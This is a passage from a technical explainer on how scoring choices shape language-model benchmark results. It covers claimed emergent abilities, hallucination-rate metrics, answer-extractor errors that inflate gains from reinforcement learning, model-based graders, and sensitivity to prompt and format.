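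The curve p^L is steep but continuous, so it looks like a sudden jump only when the experiment misses part of the rise. A small test can do this. At p = 0.3, a model gets a five-token answer right about once in 400 tries, so on a test of 100 questions it has a 78% chance of scoring zero. On 2,000 questions it would get about five right. Testing too few large models has a similar effect. The GPT-3 family that Schaeffer and colleagues studied had four sizes, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next one down. A graph of their scores has no points in that gap, where a gradual rise might have been visible.

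Multiple-choice accuracy can jump even when the answer is a single letter. The usual rule gives a point if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option. Suppose a model gives the correct option 34%, one wrong option 36%, and the other two 15% each. If a slightly better model reverses the first two figures, the score on that question goes from 0 to 1. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, which is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the rest. Lower is better, and here it improves only from 0.61 to 0.57.

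Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that tokens are not independent. In a sum, for example, one missed carry can make several digits wrong. With p = 0.9 and five tokens, exact match could be as high as 90% if all the errors fell in the same few answers, or as low as 50% if no answer contained more than one error. The formula is therefore a guide to the shape of the curve, but the score it predicts can be well off.

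### Three tests of the explanation

The first test used arithmetic, where earlier papers had reported some of the most prominent jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues had the four GPT-3 models multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. For answers of four or five digits, exact-match accuracy rose sharply with model size. When the researchers scored the same outputs by edit distance, performance improved smoothly.

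Edit distance is an odd measure of skill at addition, though. If the correct sum is 5000, the answer 4999 scores worse than 9000 because it has four wrong digits instead of one. A model can also reduce its edit distance without learning to add, by learning what sums usually look like. About 60% of the sums of two four-digit numbers have five digits, and all of those begin with 1. The smooth curve alone is therefore weak evidence that the models were gradually learning arithmetic.

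A second experiment on the same tasks provides better evidence. The researchers kept exact match but generated more test problems, so they could detect much lower scores. Every model, including the smallest, did better than chance. Exact-match scores also fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer, as p^L predicts. It is hard to get a whole four-digit sum right through surface patterns, so the small models probably had a little of the skill they had seemed to lack.

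For the second test, Schaeffer and colleagues analysed published results from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models, because they could not query most of the models behind the published claims. They first used an "emergence score", which divides the total change in performance across model sizes by the typical change from one size to the next. The score is high when most steps are small and one is large. At most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergence. In a separate list of claimed cases that Wei had labelled by hand, more than 92% were measured by multiple-choice accuracy or exact match.

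The 92% figure would be more informative alongside the share of all BIG-Bench results that use those two metrics, since common metrics will appear often in any list of cases. Schaeffer and colleagues reply in part that BIG-Bench often scores a task by several metrics, and the jumps did not appear under the others. They also point out that at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families give nearly 90,000 combinations, some of which will show a sharp rise by chance.

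BIG-Bench includes the stored outputs of LaMDA, a family of Google models, so the researchers could rescore them with a different metric. When they calculated the Brier score for tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice accuracy had jumped, the jumps disappeared.

In the third test, Schaeffer and colleagues produced jumps where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks of increasing size to compress and reconstruct images, and the average error fell smoothly. When they instead measured the share of images with an error below a fixed cut-off, the networks appeared to acquire the ability suddenly for some cut-offs. Other networks classified handwritten characters with steadily rising accuracy, but showed a jump when they had to classify every character in a set correctly to get any credit. These experiments show that a metric can create a jump, but not that it created any particular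 jump in a language model. Schaeffer and colleagues say that language models may still have emergent abilities.

### Thresholds under continuous metrics

The p^L argument assumes that a model's chance of getting a task's tokens right improves smoothly along with its overall loss. This assumption may not hold, because the overall loss is an average over all the training text, and very little of that text resembles an exam question. A model could keep getting better at predicting ordinary prose while making no progress on the exam.

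Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on as many as 3 trillion tokens. They saved a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens, tested the copies on 12 datasets, and plotted performance against loss instead of model size. Models of different sizes with the same loss performed about equally well. On eight of the datasets, performance improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, it stayed at the level of guessing until loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. Those four were MMLU, the Chinese exam benchmark C-Eval, the math word problem set GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K.

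To check whether the metric was responsible for the threshold, Du and colleagues re-scored the models on MMLU and C-Eval by the probability they gave to the correct option, and again by the Brier score. The threshold remained under both. The Brier score improved somewhat before the threshold, but Du and colleagues argue that this was not progress on the task. If there are four options that are equally often correct, a model that ignores the question and always gives option A a probability of 100% has an average Brier score of 1.5. It could improve its score to 0.75 just by becoming less confident and giving every option 25%. Before the threshold, the trained models' scores were no better than 0.75.

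Du and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the LaMDA results. They suspect that Schaeffer and colleagues divided the Brier score by the number of options, because some of the published values would otherwise be too low. If so, only the largest LaMDA model beat random guessing on the four tasks shown, and the smooth curves mostly showed models improving from worse than guessing to about as good as guessing. Even if they are wrong about the calculation, an improvement in a continuous metric counts as progress on a multiple-choice test only if the model does better than someone who has not read the questions.

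Du and colleagues found a bend in the curve, after which performance climbs gradually. This is stronger evidence that early results fail to predict later ones than that abilities arrive all at once. They applied the continuous metrics only to the two exam benchmarks and scored GSM8K by exact match, so the p^L explanation could still account for the GSM8K threshold. The value of 2.2 holds only for their training text and the way they split it into tokens, so another developer could not use it as a warning level.

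Most studies also train only one model at each size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained 200 small models at each size on addition. The models differed only in the random seed, the number that determines a model's starting weights and the order of its training data. They were trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, with some models doing well and others failing. Someone who trained a single model at each size could therefore see a sudden jump or a steady climb, depending on the seeds. The share of the 200 models that succeeded mostly rose gradually with size.

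Zhao and colleagues re-scored the models with a metric that has no cut-off, the loss on the worst-predicted token in each answer, averaged over the problems. The two clusters remained, so exact match had not caused them. They first appeared at a fairly definite size, when the network reached three layers or two attention heads (units that relate tokens to one another) per layer. Most models of that size still failed, so a study with one model per size would probably have placed the start of the ability too late.

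Training a large model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues approximated the experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a pretrained model with half a billion parameters. They made 80 versions of it, each with the last attention layer and the output layer reset to random values, and trained each version further on a mixture of news articles and MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10% of the mixture, one cluster of models scored close to 0% on the benchmark and another scored 25% or more. The models also formed more than one cluster when measured by their loss on the correct answers. Versions of the larger Qwen2.5-1.5B split into clusters too, but reached similar scores with a much smaller share of MMLU questions.

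Random guessing on MMLU gives 25%, so a model that scores near zero is failing to produce a valid option. The gap between these clusters comes largely from whether models follow the answer format. The models in the upper cluster had learned to answer multiple-choice questions, but only those well above 25% had also shown knowledge of the subjects. Part of a jump in MMLU scores may therefore reflect a real and sudden change in the model that has little to do with its knowledge of subjects such as history or chemistry.

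### When a nearly right answer is wrong

A continuous metric can reveal gradual progress, but partly correct answers are useless for some tasks. A bank transfer with one wrong digit goes to the wrong account or moves the wrong amount. For tasks like this, exact match measures what the user needs, and a steep rise in the score reflects a real change in how useful the model is. If an answer has 20 tokens and the probability p of getting each one right rises from 0.9 to 0.99, exact match rises from 12% to 82%. That could make a useless model worth using, even though the average number of wrong tokens falls only from 2 to 0.2.

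The continuous metric is more useful for forecasting what the next model will do. Exact match on 20-token answers stays near zero for a long time, so a forecaster who tracks it may conclude that models aren't improving. By tracking p, the forecaster could see the rise coming and estimate when exact match will follow. A safety team may need both metrics, to get early warning of a dangerous skill and to know when a model can carry out a task without a fatal mistake.

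Schaeffer and colleagues established that a jump in exact match or multiple-choice accuracy does not by itself show a jump in what models have learned. Their case is strongest on GPT-3 arithmetic, where a larger test revealed some skill in models that had appeared to have none. They also wrote that metric choice is "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities, but later results count against this stronger claim. Du and colleagues found a threshold on MMLU and C-Eval that remained when they changed the metric. Zhao and colleagues showed that training runs can divide into successes and failures under a continuous metric, though they used small models and partly reset copies of two larger ones. A forecaster who switches to a continuous metric will avoid some false surprises but can still miss an ability that has not begun to improve.

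### Accuracy and the reward for guessing

The choice of metric also affects how models rank on tests of factual knowledge. Plain accuracy gives zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. A hypothetical test of 100 questions shows how this can change the order of three models.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy | Right minus wrong | Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly |
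|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% | 20 | 100% |
| Model B | 50 | 5 | 45 | 50% | 45 | 10% |
| Model C | 10 | 1 | 89 | 10% | 9 | 1% |

All three columns use the same graded answers, but Model A comes first on accuracy, B on right minus wrong, and C on the last measure, because C rarely answers. A quiz contestant would prefer A's answers, and a lawyer who has to rely on the answers without checking them would probably prefer B's.

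The best penalty for a wrong answer depends on how much harm a mistake does. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses w points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above w/(1 + w). That threshold is 50% for a penalty of one point and 90% for a penalty of nine. With no penalty, any guess that could be right raises the expected score. Model A outscores Model B only when w is below about 0.29.

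Artificial Analysis runs a test that reports all three measures. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced it with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, to measure both what models know and whether they recognise the gaps in their knowledge. The current version has 3,000 questions. A grading model marks each answer as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines a third measure, the "hallucination rate", as

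incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

The denominator leaves out every question the model answered correctly, so the rate measures how often the model gives a wrong answer when it does not give a right one.

In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had a hallucination rate of 59% at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). In late October the firm had reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Astra nevertheless had the second-highest accuracy of any model, behind Claude Fable 5.2, and its hallucination rate does not mean that it gets most questions wrong.

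A model can have both high accuracy and a high hallucination rate. At maximum effort, Fable has the leaderboard's highest accuracy, 79%, and highest net score, 67. The 12-point difference means that it answered about 12% of all questions incorrectly. The questions it didn't answer correctly make up 21% of the total, so its hallucination rate is about 12/21, or 57%.

The rates also limit how many wrong answers the other models could have given. Astra's accuracy is below 79%, so it answered at least 12% of all questions incorrectly (59% of at least 21%). Argon answered at most 4% incorrectly and Carbon at most 11%, whatever their accuracies, so both Gemini models gave fewer wrong answers than Astra. The rate for Opus 5.5 is much less informative without its accuracy. A rate of 50% would mean 10 wrong answers in 100 for a model with 80% accuracy, and 30 in 100 for one with 40%.

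A low hallucination rate is not evidence of knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the current Artificial Analysis leaderboard, at 8%. On an earlier version, the even smaller MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest, at 1%. On another earlier version, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, at 57%, while Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate, at 17%.

A developer can reduce guessing without giving up correct answers. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, compared with 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and was no less accurate. The 51% came from the older set of questions, so the 59% in November does not show that the newer Astra guesses more.

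The firm's overall Intelligence Index combines two of these measures in a way that can lower a model's score when it answers one more question correctly and makes no additional mistakes. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy makes up 10% of the index and one minus the hallucination rate makes up 5%. A model with 79 right answers in 100, 12 wrong and 9 declined or partial would get 7.9 points for accuracy and about 2.14 for its hallucination rate, or 10.04 in total. If it then answered one of the declined questions correctly, it would get 8 points for accuracy. But its hallucination rate would rise from 12/21 to 12/20, which would reduce the second part to 2 points and the total to 10.

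## Re-reading the same outputs with a different answer extractor

The answer extractor, the program that finds the final answer in a model's text, is often a few lines of pattern matching. It can miss a correct answer or return a stray letter or number that isn't the model's answer. Researchers can measure these errors by re-scoring stored outputs with a different extractor and the same metric.

### Where extractors look for an answer

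Most extractors search for one specific pattern. Many mathematics tests ask for the final answer inside `\boxed{}`, a typesetting command that draws a frame around a formula, and their extractors read the contents of the last box. Others look for a line such as "Answer: B", or take the last option letter or the last number anywhere in the text. Each rule fails on some outputs that a person would easily understand. In these constructed examples, the correct answer is B in the first three rows and 12 in the last.

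| What the extractor reads | Output | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| The last box | "The correct answer is B." | nothing |
| A line "Answer: X" | "The speed is `\boxed{B}`." | nothing |
| The last option letter | "The answer is B, not C." | C |
| The last number | "The total is 12, up from 9." | 9 |

Extractors that require a boxed answer or an answer line tend to miss answers, while those that accept any letter or number nearly always return something, even when the text contains no answer. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks and found an extreme case of this in SecEval. SecEval limits answers to five tokens, but the service that hosts GPT-5.4 requires a limit of at least 16, so every request failed. The extractor then searched the error messages for letters, a few of which happened to match the reference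 answers, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%.

### One set of outputs, four different gains

Developers often train a model on mathematics problems by reinforcement learning. If the trained model then outscores its base model on tests in other subjects, they may conclude that its reasoning has improved in general. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) measured how much of the score gain comes from the answer extractor.

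One comparison was between Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters, and a version that the SimpleRL-Zoo project had trained further. On a question about a runner's average speed, the base model ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." and the trained model ended with B in a box. Both answers were right, but an extractor that reads only boxes marks the base model's answer wrong.

Lyu gave both models 500 questions from ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, and ran two extractors on the outputs. The first came from public code and reads only the last box. Lyu wrote the second, the "fixed extractor", to treat the two models alike. It accepts a letter in a box, alone on a line, or after "the answer is", "Answer:", "option" or "choice". If it finds none of these, it counts the answer as wrong.

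The trained model's accuracy minus the base model's is the reported gain when the public extractor reads both models, and the fixed-extractor gain when Lyu's extractor does. Lyu calls the difference between these two gains the format gain:

format gain = reported gain − fixed-extractor gain

On ARC-Challenge, the reported gain was 30.6 points and the fixed-extractor gain was 9.8 points. The format gain was the remaining 20.8 points, or 68% of the reported gain.

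Even 9.8 points is probably too high. The fixed extractor found no answer in 56 of the base model's outputs and 7 of the trained model's. An extractor from the Qwen2.5-Math project found the correct letter in 43 of those 56. Most of them gave the chosen option in full on a line of its own, a form Lyu's rules do not cover.

| Extractor | Where it looks | Gain on the same outputs |
|---|---|---|
| simple-evals | a line "Answer: X" | −1.8 points |
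| Qwen2.5-Math | the last box, then the text | +1.0 |
| Lyu's fixed extractor | a box, then stated answers in the text | +9.8 |
| MATH evaluation code | the last box only | +30.6 |

If the Qwen2.5-Math reading is right, reinforcement learning improved the answers by about one point, and 97% of the 30.6-point gain came from changes in their format. Lyu also had language models read the full outputs for 80 of the questions, and they judged both models right 90% of the time. A sample of 80 could easily miss a difference of a few points, but it makes a 30-point gain in correct answers very hard to believe.

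### The pooled result for four pairs of models

Lyu ran the same comparison on MMLU and MMLU-Pro, a harder version with up to ten options per question. None of the three tests is in the domain that the training rewarded. Each model answered every question under two prompts, one of which asked for the final letter in a box.

The main result pools 46 comparisons from four pairs of 7B models. Lyu included a comparison only if it showed a clear gain with the public extractor and the fixed extractor could find answers in at least half of each model's outputs, at similar rates for the two models. The average gain was 22.5 points with the public extractors and 4.0 with the fixed extractor, so 82% of the reported gain was format gain. The 95% interval is 77% to 87%, which accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of questions. When Lyu included every readable comparison with a nonzero reported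 gain, the share fell to 75%.

The gap arises because base and trained models write their answers in different places. When the fixed extractor found an answer, the output contained a box 27% of the time for base models and 58% of the time for trained models. On the mathematics tests MATH-500 and GSM8K, both kinds of model boxed at least 96% of their answers, and the box-only extractors showed almost no format gain.

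The result could have been an artifact of Lyu's own extractor, so two language models independently read 2,720 of the responses, and a third settled their disagreements. They were given the question and the response but not the reference answer or the name of the model that wrote the response. By their readings, format accounted for 77% of the reported gain. When the fixed extractor found a letter, their readings matched it 98.6% of the time. The sample was too small to tell whether 77% and 82% really differ, and no person has checked the readings.

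Different public extractors also gave different results on identical outputs. For each combination of model pair, benchmark and prompt, Lyu compared the largest and smallest gains measured with the extractors. The median difference was 15 points, or 10 without the two extractors from simple-evals, which search for an answer line that neither prompt requested. An extractor can also understate a real gain. On free-form mathematics, the gain measured with two extractors that take the last number in the text was about a quarter smaller than with the fixed extractor.

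### How far the 82% reaches

Most of the 82% comes from a single rule, which is to read only the last box. Two of the public extractors follow it, and together they account for 89% of the reported gain in the pool. Lyu applied them to MMLU, MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge, although their own projects do not use them on those benchmarks. In the comparisons contributed by the Qwen2.5-Math extractor, which could also read letters in the text, format made up 56% of the gain. The four pairs also use only three base models, and all the trained versions come from one research group's SimpleRL projects.

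The effect almost vanished on a larger pair, Qwen2.5-32B and a version of it trained with a different recipe, DAPO. Only 2% of the reported gain on this pair was format gain, with an interval from −19% to 20%. The 32B base model used a box in 99% of its outputs when the prompt asked for one, and the trained model used one in only 15% when the prompt did not ask. So neither prompt produced the contrast that had caused the extractors' errors at 7B. Lyu had said in advance that a format share below 40% on this pair would limit the main result to models of 7B and below. A single pair can't show whether the model's size, the training recipe or the base model made the difference.

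In a pilot run with another prompt, format accounted for 31% of the MMLU gain for one of the four 7B pairs, compared with 88% and 86% under the two main prompts. A low format share does not necessarily mean that the answers improved. The base model gave no readable answer in 45% of its pilot outputs, compared with 24% for the trained model. Where the fixed extractor could read an answer, the two models were almost equally accurate, at 55.8% and 56.7%. Most of the remaining gain therefore came from stating an answer more often, which Lyu's formula does not count as format. The pilot also used different questions and half the output limit, so the prompt may not fully explain the lower format share.

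The fixed extractor can also give misleading scores. In a pilot with Llama-3.1-8B, the model's score on 100 questions fell 19 points after reinforcement learning because training had moved answers out of the places the extractor searches. On the outputs the extractor could parse, the trained model was right 75.5% of the time and the base model 73.8%.

Lyu did not break down any published gain. The SimpleRL-Zoo paper reports that training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 38.0% to 56.6% on MMLU. On Lyu's outputs for the same pair, using the prompt that asks for a boxed answer, the score rose from 53.6% to 57.4% with the fixed extractor and from 24.0% to 55.8% with the box-only extractor. The three scores for the trained model are within two points of each other, so the gains differ almost entirely because the base model's scores differ. Errors in extracting the base model's answers would produce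 this pattern, but SimpleRL-Zoo used its own prompt and a higher temperature, so other causes are possible. For a different pair, an independent group published a gain of 3.8 points on MMLU-Pro. The change for that pair was between −1.6 and 2.4 points with the fixed extractor and at least 15.6 points with the box-only extractor, so the published result shows no sign of a large gain from format.

To see how often the problem could arise, Lyu checked how 18 recent releases of reasoning models had scored multiple-choice questions in subjects outside the training domain. Thirteen of them reported 17 such results. For 13 of the 17, the evaluators extracted the answer from generated text. For one, they compared the probabilities that the model gave to each option, which needs no extractor. The other three results came with no explanation of the method. Lyu did not choose the releases by a stated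 rule, and the count shows only that a format gain is possible in most of these results.

### Re-reading other benchmarks

The same kind of error can also change model rankings outside reinforcement learning experiments. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the unpublished problems of the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad. Most problems ask for a list of answers, and the scoring program compares each line with the reference in the same position, so one extra or missing line can make every later answer count as wrong. The researchers wrote a parser that removed item labels and repaired incorrectly formatted lists.

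| Model | Score before parsing | Score after parsing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.0 | 75.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.2 | 52.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 49.6 | 56.4 |

The parser moved Gemini from third place to second. Sánchez and colleagues sent the two best frontier models to the olympiad's human jury, so the jury graded Gemini but not GPT-5.6 Sol. It gave Claude a gold-medal score and Gemini a silver-medal score. These marks are not a direct check on the parser, because the jury also graded the models' explanations.

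*Procedural-Skill SFT Across Capacity Tiers* (Strozzi, 2026) reports results in which an answer-extraction error made a small model appear to beat a much stronger one. Strozzi trained a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model on worked solutions that ended with a line beginning "ANSWER:", then tested it on 200 reasoning tasks. For 167 of them, the extractor looked for exactly that line. The small model scored 82.5%, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which had no such training, scored 80.0%. When Claude Opus 4.7 read the same responses in full, the small model's score rose to 91.5% and Haiku's to 98.5%.

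The original scoring had also given an untrained 4-billion-parameter model 0 out of 200. The model scored about 85% when Opus read its outputs, but Strozzi generated new outputs for that test, so the difference can't be attributed to the extractor alone. A missing answer line also cannot explain the zeros on the 33 tasks that the extractor did not grade.

The language of the question can affect whether a model follows the answer format. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) reports a test of 15 models in English and Korean, with instructions in both languages to put the answer in a box. For Gemma-3-4B, extraction failed on 13% of the English responses and 98% of the Korean ones. The researchers first counted these failures as wrong answers because they considered following Korean instructions part of being able to use Korean. They then wrote better extraction rules for Korean, which cut the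 failure rate to 1%, and rescored all the responses. The ranking of the 15 models barely changed, with a correlation of 0.99 between the old order and the new. Most of the other models had followed the format from the start, so the large correction to Gemma-3-4B's score hardly affected the correlation, though it matters to anyone deciding whether to use that model in Korean.

RedSage-Bench, another of the cybersecurity tests that Berriche and colleagues audited, reports three scores from the same outputs without naming one as official. The model Primus-Merged scores 0.3% if the output must equal the reference answer exactly, and 80.0% if the output only has to begin with it. In another test, the prompt requires the last line of the response to contain a code describing a software flaw's severity, but the extractor takes the last such code anywhere in the response. Reading only the last line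 gave a different result for 30% of the responses in which at least one of the two methods found a code.

### What a second reading cannot recover

Re-reading works only if the outputs contain the answer. The prompt for CyberMetric, a test of 500 security questions, included an answer template with a literal placeholder. Two models returned mostly empty outputs, a third copied the placeholder, and a fourth continued writing the instructions. The worst affected model scored 90.9 points below its peers. A different extractor could not have found answers in the empty outputs, but all four models gave valid responses when Berriche and colleagues removed the placeholder and ran them again.

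Scores also depend on how a benchmark counts outputs in which the extractor can't find an answer. On a task that asks for the underlying weakness behind a software flaw, the extractor found an answer in only 2 of Gemma-4's 1,000 outputs, and both were correct. The benchmark's own code excluded the other 998 and reported 100%. Counting them as wrong gives 0.2%. Neither figure is a good measure of Gemma-4's knowledge of software flaws. With a standard prompt, new settings and a model to read the answers, Gemma-4 scored 70.9%.

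A second extractor measures the errors made in extracting answers from one set of outputs. It cannot show what the model would have written if the prompt had been clearer, or distinguish a model that cannot answer from one that misunderstood how to answer. Researchers have to run the model again to find that out.

If rewording a prompt leads a model to write "I choose B" instead of "Answer: B", a strict extractor will miss the answer, and measured accuracy will drop even though the model's choice is the same. Lyu, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) traced much of the apparent sensitivity of models to prompt wording to this kind of scoring. Researchers who change the prompt should therefore check the extractor before concluding that the model's answers have changed.

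### Strict and lenient scoring during training

In reinforcement learning, the extractor also affects which outputs are rewarded. A correct answer in the wrong place gets no reward, so training pushes the model to put its answers where the extractor can find them. If the developer then measures progress with the same extractor, the model's measured accuracy will rise even if its answers are no better.

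Researchers can track this by scoring the model's outputs twice at each stage of training, once strictly (only answers in the required format count) and once leniently. Suppose a model's strict score rises from 35% to 63% while its lenient score rises from 60% to 65%. The strict score has gained 28 points, but only 5 of those reflect an increase in the correct answers found by lenient scoring.

Lyu describes several studies that found this pattern. Lingheng Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) saw strict accuracy rise far more than lenient accuracy during training. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) found that, within the training domain, most of the gain in the strict score came from it catching up with the lenient one. Xiaomi's MiMo team observed in 2025 that the first steps of reinforcement learning mainly adapted the model to the extractor.

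In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) measured the change in format directly. They had trained a model to reason in Greek, and 24% of its answers lacked the final line the prompt requested. Reinforcement learning cut this to 2.5%. The rate stayed flat in a control run with random rewards, so the improvement came from rewarding correct answers, not from further training alone.

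Format can also vary by chance. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained another model three times on the same examples, changing only the random seed. The share of answers without the requested line was 10%, 41% and 3% across the three runs. Their scorer looks for an answer elsewhere in the text when the line is missing, and it gave the runs 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. The run that omitted the line most often had the lowest accuracy even under this lenient scoring, and its results on logic questions also collapsed. A strict scorer would have exaggerated the gap between the runs, but part of that gap was real.

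### Better readers and their errors

A model that reads the whole response can recognise an answer in almost any form, but it makes its own errors. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of grading the outputs of 36 models on 15 tests. Every prompt asked the model to end with "Final answer:" and its answer. The conventional method searched for that phrase and compared what followed with the reference answer.

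The conventional answer extractor made two kinds of error. On free-form mathematics, it scored Llama-3 70B 30 points too low, 29 of them because it failed to find the final answer. On questions about a given passage, it found Gemma-3 27B's answers easily but scored the model 29 points too low, because the answers were often too wordy to match the reference. A better search pattern would raise Llama's score but not Gemma's. On multiple-choice tests, these errors lowered Qwen-3 32B by about 18 places in the ranking of 36 models.

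The researchers also tested language models as readers and trained a small one with 210 million parameters. The table gives the share of answers each reader judged correctly on three tests. CoQA consists of questions about a passage.

| Reader | MMLU | MATH | CoQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search pattern | 88.1% | 73.3% | 67.0% |
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 50.2% | 58.7% | 75.2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 98.3% | 94.1% | 90.0% |
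| Trained reader, 0.2B | 98.5% | 93.7% | 88.2% |

An untrained small model can thus be a worse reader than a search pattern. The trained reader is about as accurate as a model more than 50 times its size, and takes about a fifth of a second per answer on a laptop processor. But accuracy here means agreement with a larger language model, Nemotron-Super, which also supplied the roughly one million judgements used for training. The trained reader may therefore have learned some of Nemotron's mistakes, which the test would count as correct. Eleven people checked 3,212 of Nemotron's judgements and agreed with 97.5% of them, which limits how common such mistakes can be overall, though they could still be concentrated in a few models or kinds of question. Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) found that model-based extractors make systematic errors, while rule-based ones often underestimate models.

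Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), also cited by Lyu, go further and argue that answer matching should replace multiple-choice testing. In answer matching, the model writes a free answer without seeing any options, and a second model decides whether it means the same as the reference. This would remove the search for a letter, but the whole score would depend on the kind of judgement that is hardest for readers. Even the best reader in the table was wrong about one CoQA answer in ten.

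Another way to avoid the extractor is to compare the probabilities that the model assigns to each option, without generating any text. EleutherAI's evaluation library does this by default for MMLU. But this measures something different from the answer a user would receive, and it raises some models' scores while lowering others'. On RedSage-Bench, Berriche and colleagues found that Gemma-4 scored 45.7% when they extracted answers from its text and 86.6% when they compared probabilities. Qwen3.6 scored 85.9% from text and 59.2% by probabilities.

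An easier precaution is to report the extraction rate, the share of outputs in which the extractor finds an answer. On Qwen2.5-7B's outputs for the three multiple-choice tests, Lyu measured a rate of about 6% for simple-evals, 31% for the box-only MATH code and 92% for the Qwen2.5-Math extractor. A developer who saw the first two figures before training anything would know not to trust the base model's score.

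However, a high rate does not prove that the extractor is reading answers correctly. On Mistral-7B's outputs, the MATH code had a rate of 4%, while an extractor from Open-Reasoner-Zero reached 66%. Both look for the last box, but the Open-Reasoner-Zero extractor returns the whole response when it finds none. Because Lyu graded multiple-choice answers by their first character, a response that began with the word "Answer" counted as a choice of option A.

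Even after improving an extractor, researchers still have to read some of the outputs. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* reports a manual check of 160 of the responses in which the improved Korean extractor still found no answer. Only two contained a valid answer. The others gave irrelevant explanations, repeated the options or never answered, so the researchers could count them as wrong with some confidence.

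## Changing the prompt, the required format or the run settings

If a model scores lower when researchers rerun it with a different required answer format, it may have reached the right answer but written it in a form the grader can't parse, which a better answer extractor could fix. Or the new format may have changed how the model worked on the problem and led it to a wrong answer.

### New labels for the same options

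Lim and Lim (2025), in *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, ran 20 instruction-tuned models on MMLU and MMLU-Pro with three sets of option labels: letters, ordinary numerals and Roman numerals. The prompt told the model to reply with only the label. A reply had to match the correct label exactly, so "A. Bladder" would have scored zero where the answer was A. These are some of the MMLU results:

| Model | A/B/C/D | 1/2/3/4 | I/II/III/IV |
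|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 20 models | 42.2% | 63.1% | 32.6% |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 0.03% | 64.4% | 0% |
| Llama 8B | 29.1% | 65.4% | 2.9% |
| Qwen 32B | 79.9% | 79.6% | 78.7% |
| OLMo-2 32B | 71.1% | 72.3% | 71.6% |

Phi-3's near-zero scores are far below the 25% expected from guessing, so they must come from the form of its replies. A second experiment suggests that the same problem affected many of the models. Lim and Lim removed the text of the options and left only the labels. The models, which could then only guess, averaged 23.3% with numerals but 13.9% with letters. If a guess is right a quarter of the time, about 93% of replies must have been valid with numerals, but only about 56% with letters. Unusable replies therefore probably explain most of the gap between letters and numerals in the main experiment, and they reveal little about what the models know.

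Larger models were not always more stable. The two 32B models' scores varied by about 1 point, but one 70B Llama model's scores ranged from 8% to 81%. The researchers had compressed every model to 4-bit precision to save memory, which may have made some of them worse at following instructions.

Small changes like these can reorder a leaderboard. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues, 2024) found that changing the order of the options or the method of selecting an answer moved models by up to eight places.

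### The dispute over JSON

Software often needs a model's answer in JSON, a text format that stores data in named fields. A developer can ask for JSON in the prompt or enforce it with constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would break the format.

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, concluded that requiring a specific answer format significantly reduces models' reasoning ability. They compared free-form answers with JSON and other formats on math word problems and two simple puzzles. In Last Letter, the model joins the last letters of several names. In Shuffled Objects, it tracks items through a series of swaps.

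Their results show both kinds of loss. When they asked Claude 3 Haiku for JSON without specifying the fields, it scored 87% on the math problems. When they specified the fields, it scored 23%, and about 60% of its JSON replies could not be parsed, so unreadable answers could account for most of the fall. On Last Letter, Llama-3-8B lost 38 points even though only 0.15% of its replies failed to parse. GPT-3.5 Turbo failed on the same puzzle because, in JSON mode, all its replies put the answer field before the reasoning field. Since a language model writes from beginning to end, it gave its answer before any visible reasoning.

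JSON mode lowered scores in some cases, but it considerably improved Gemini 1.5 Flash's score on a medical test with 49 possible diagnoses, perhaps because it restricted the model to the permitted answers.

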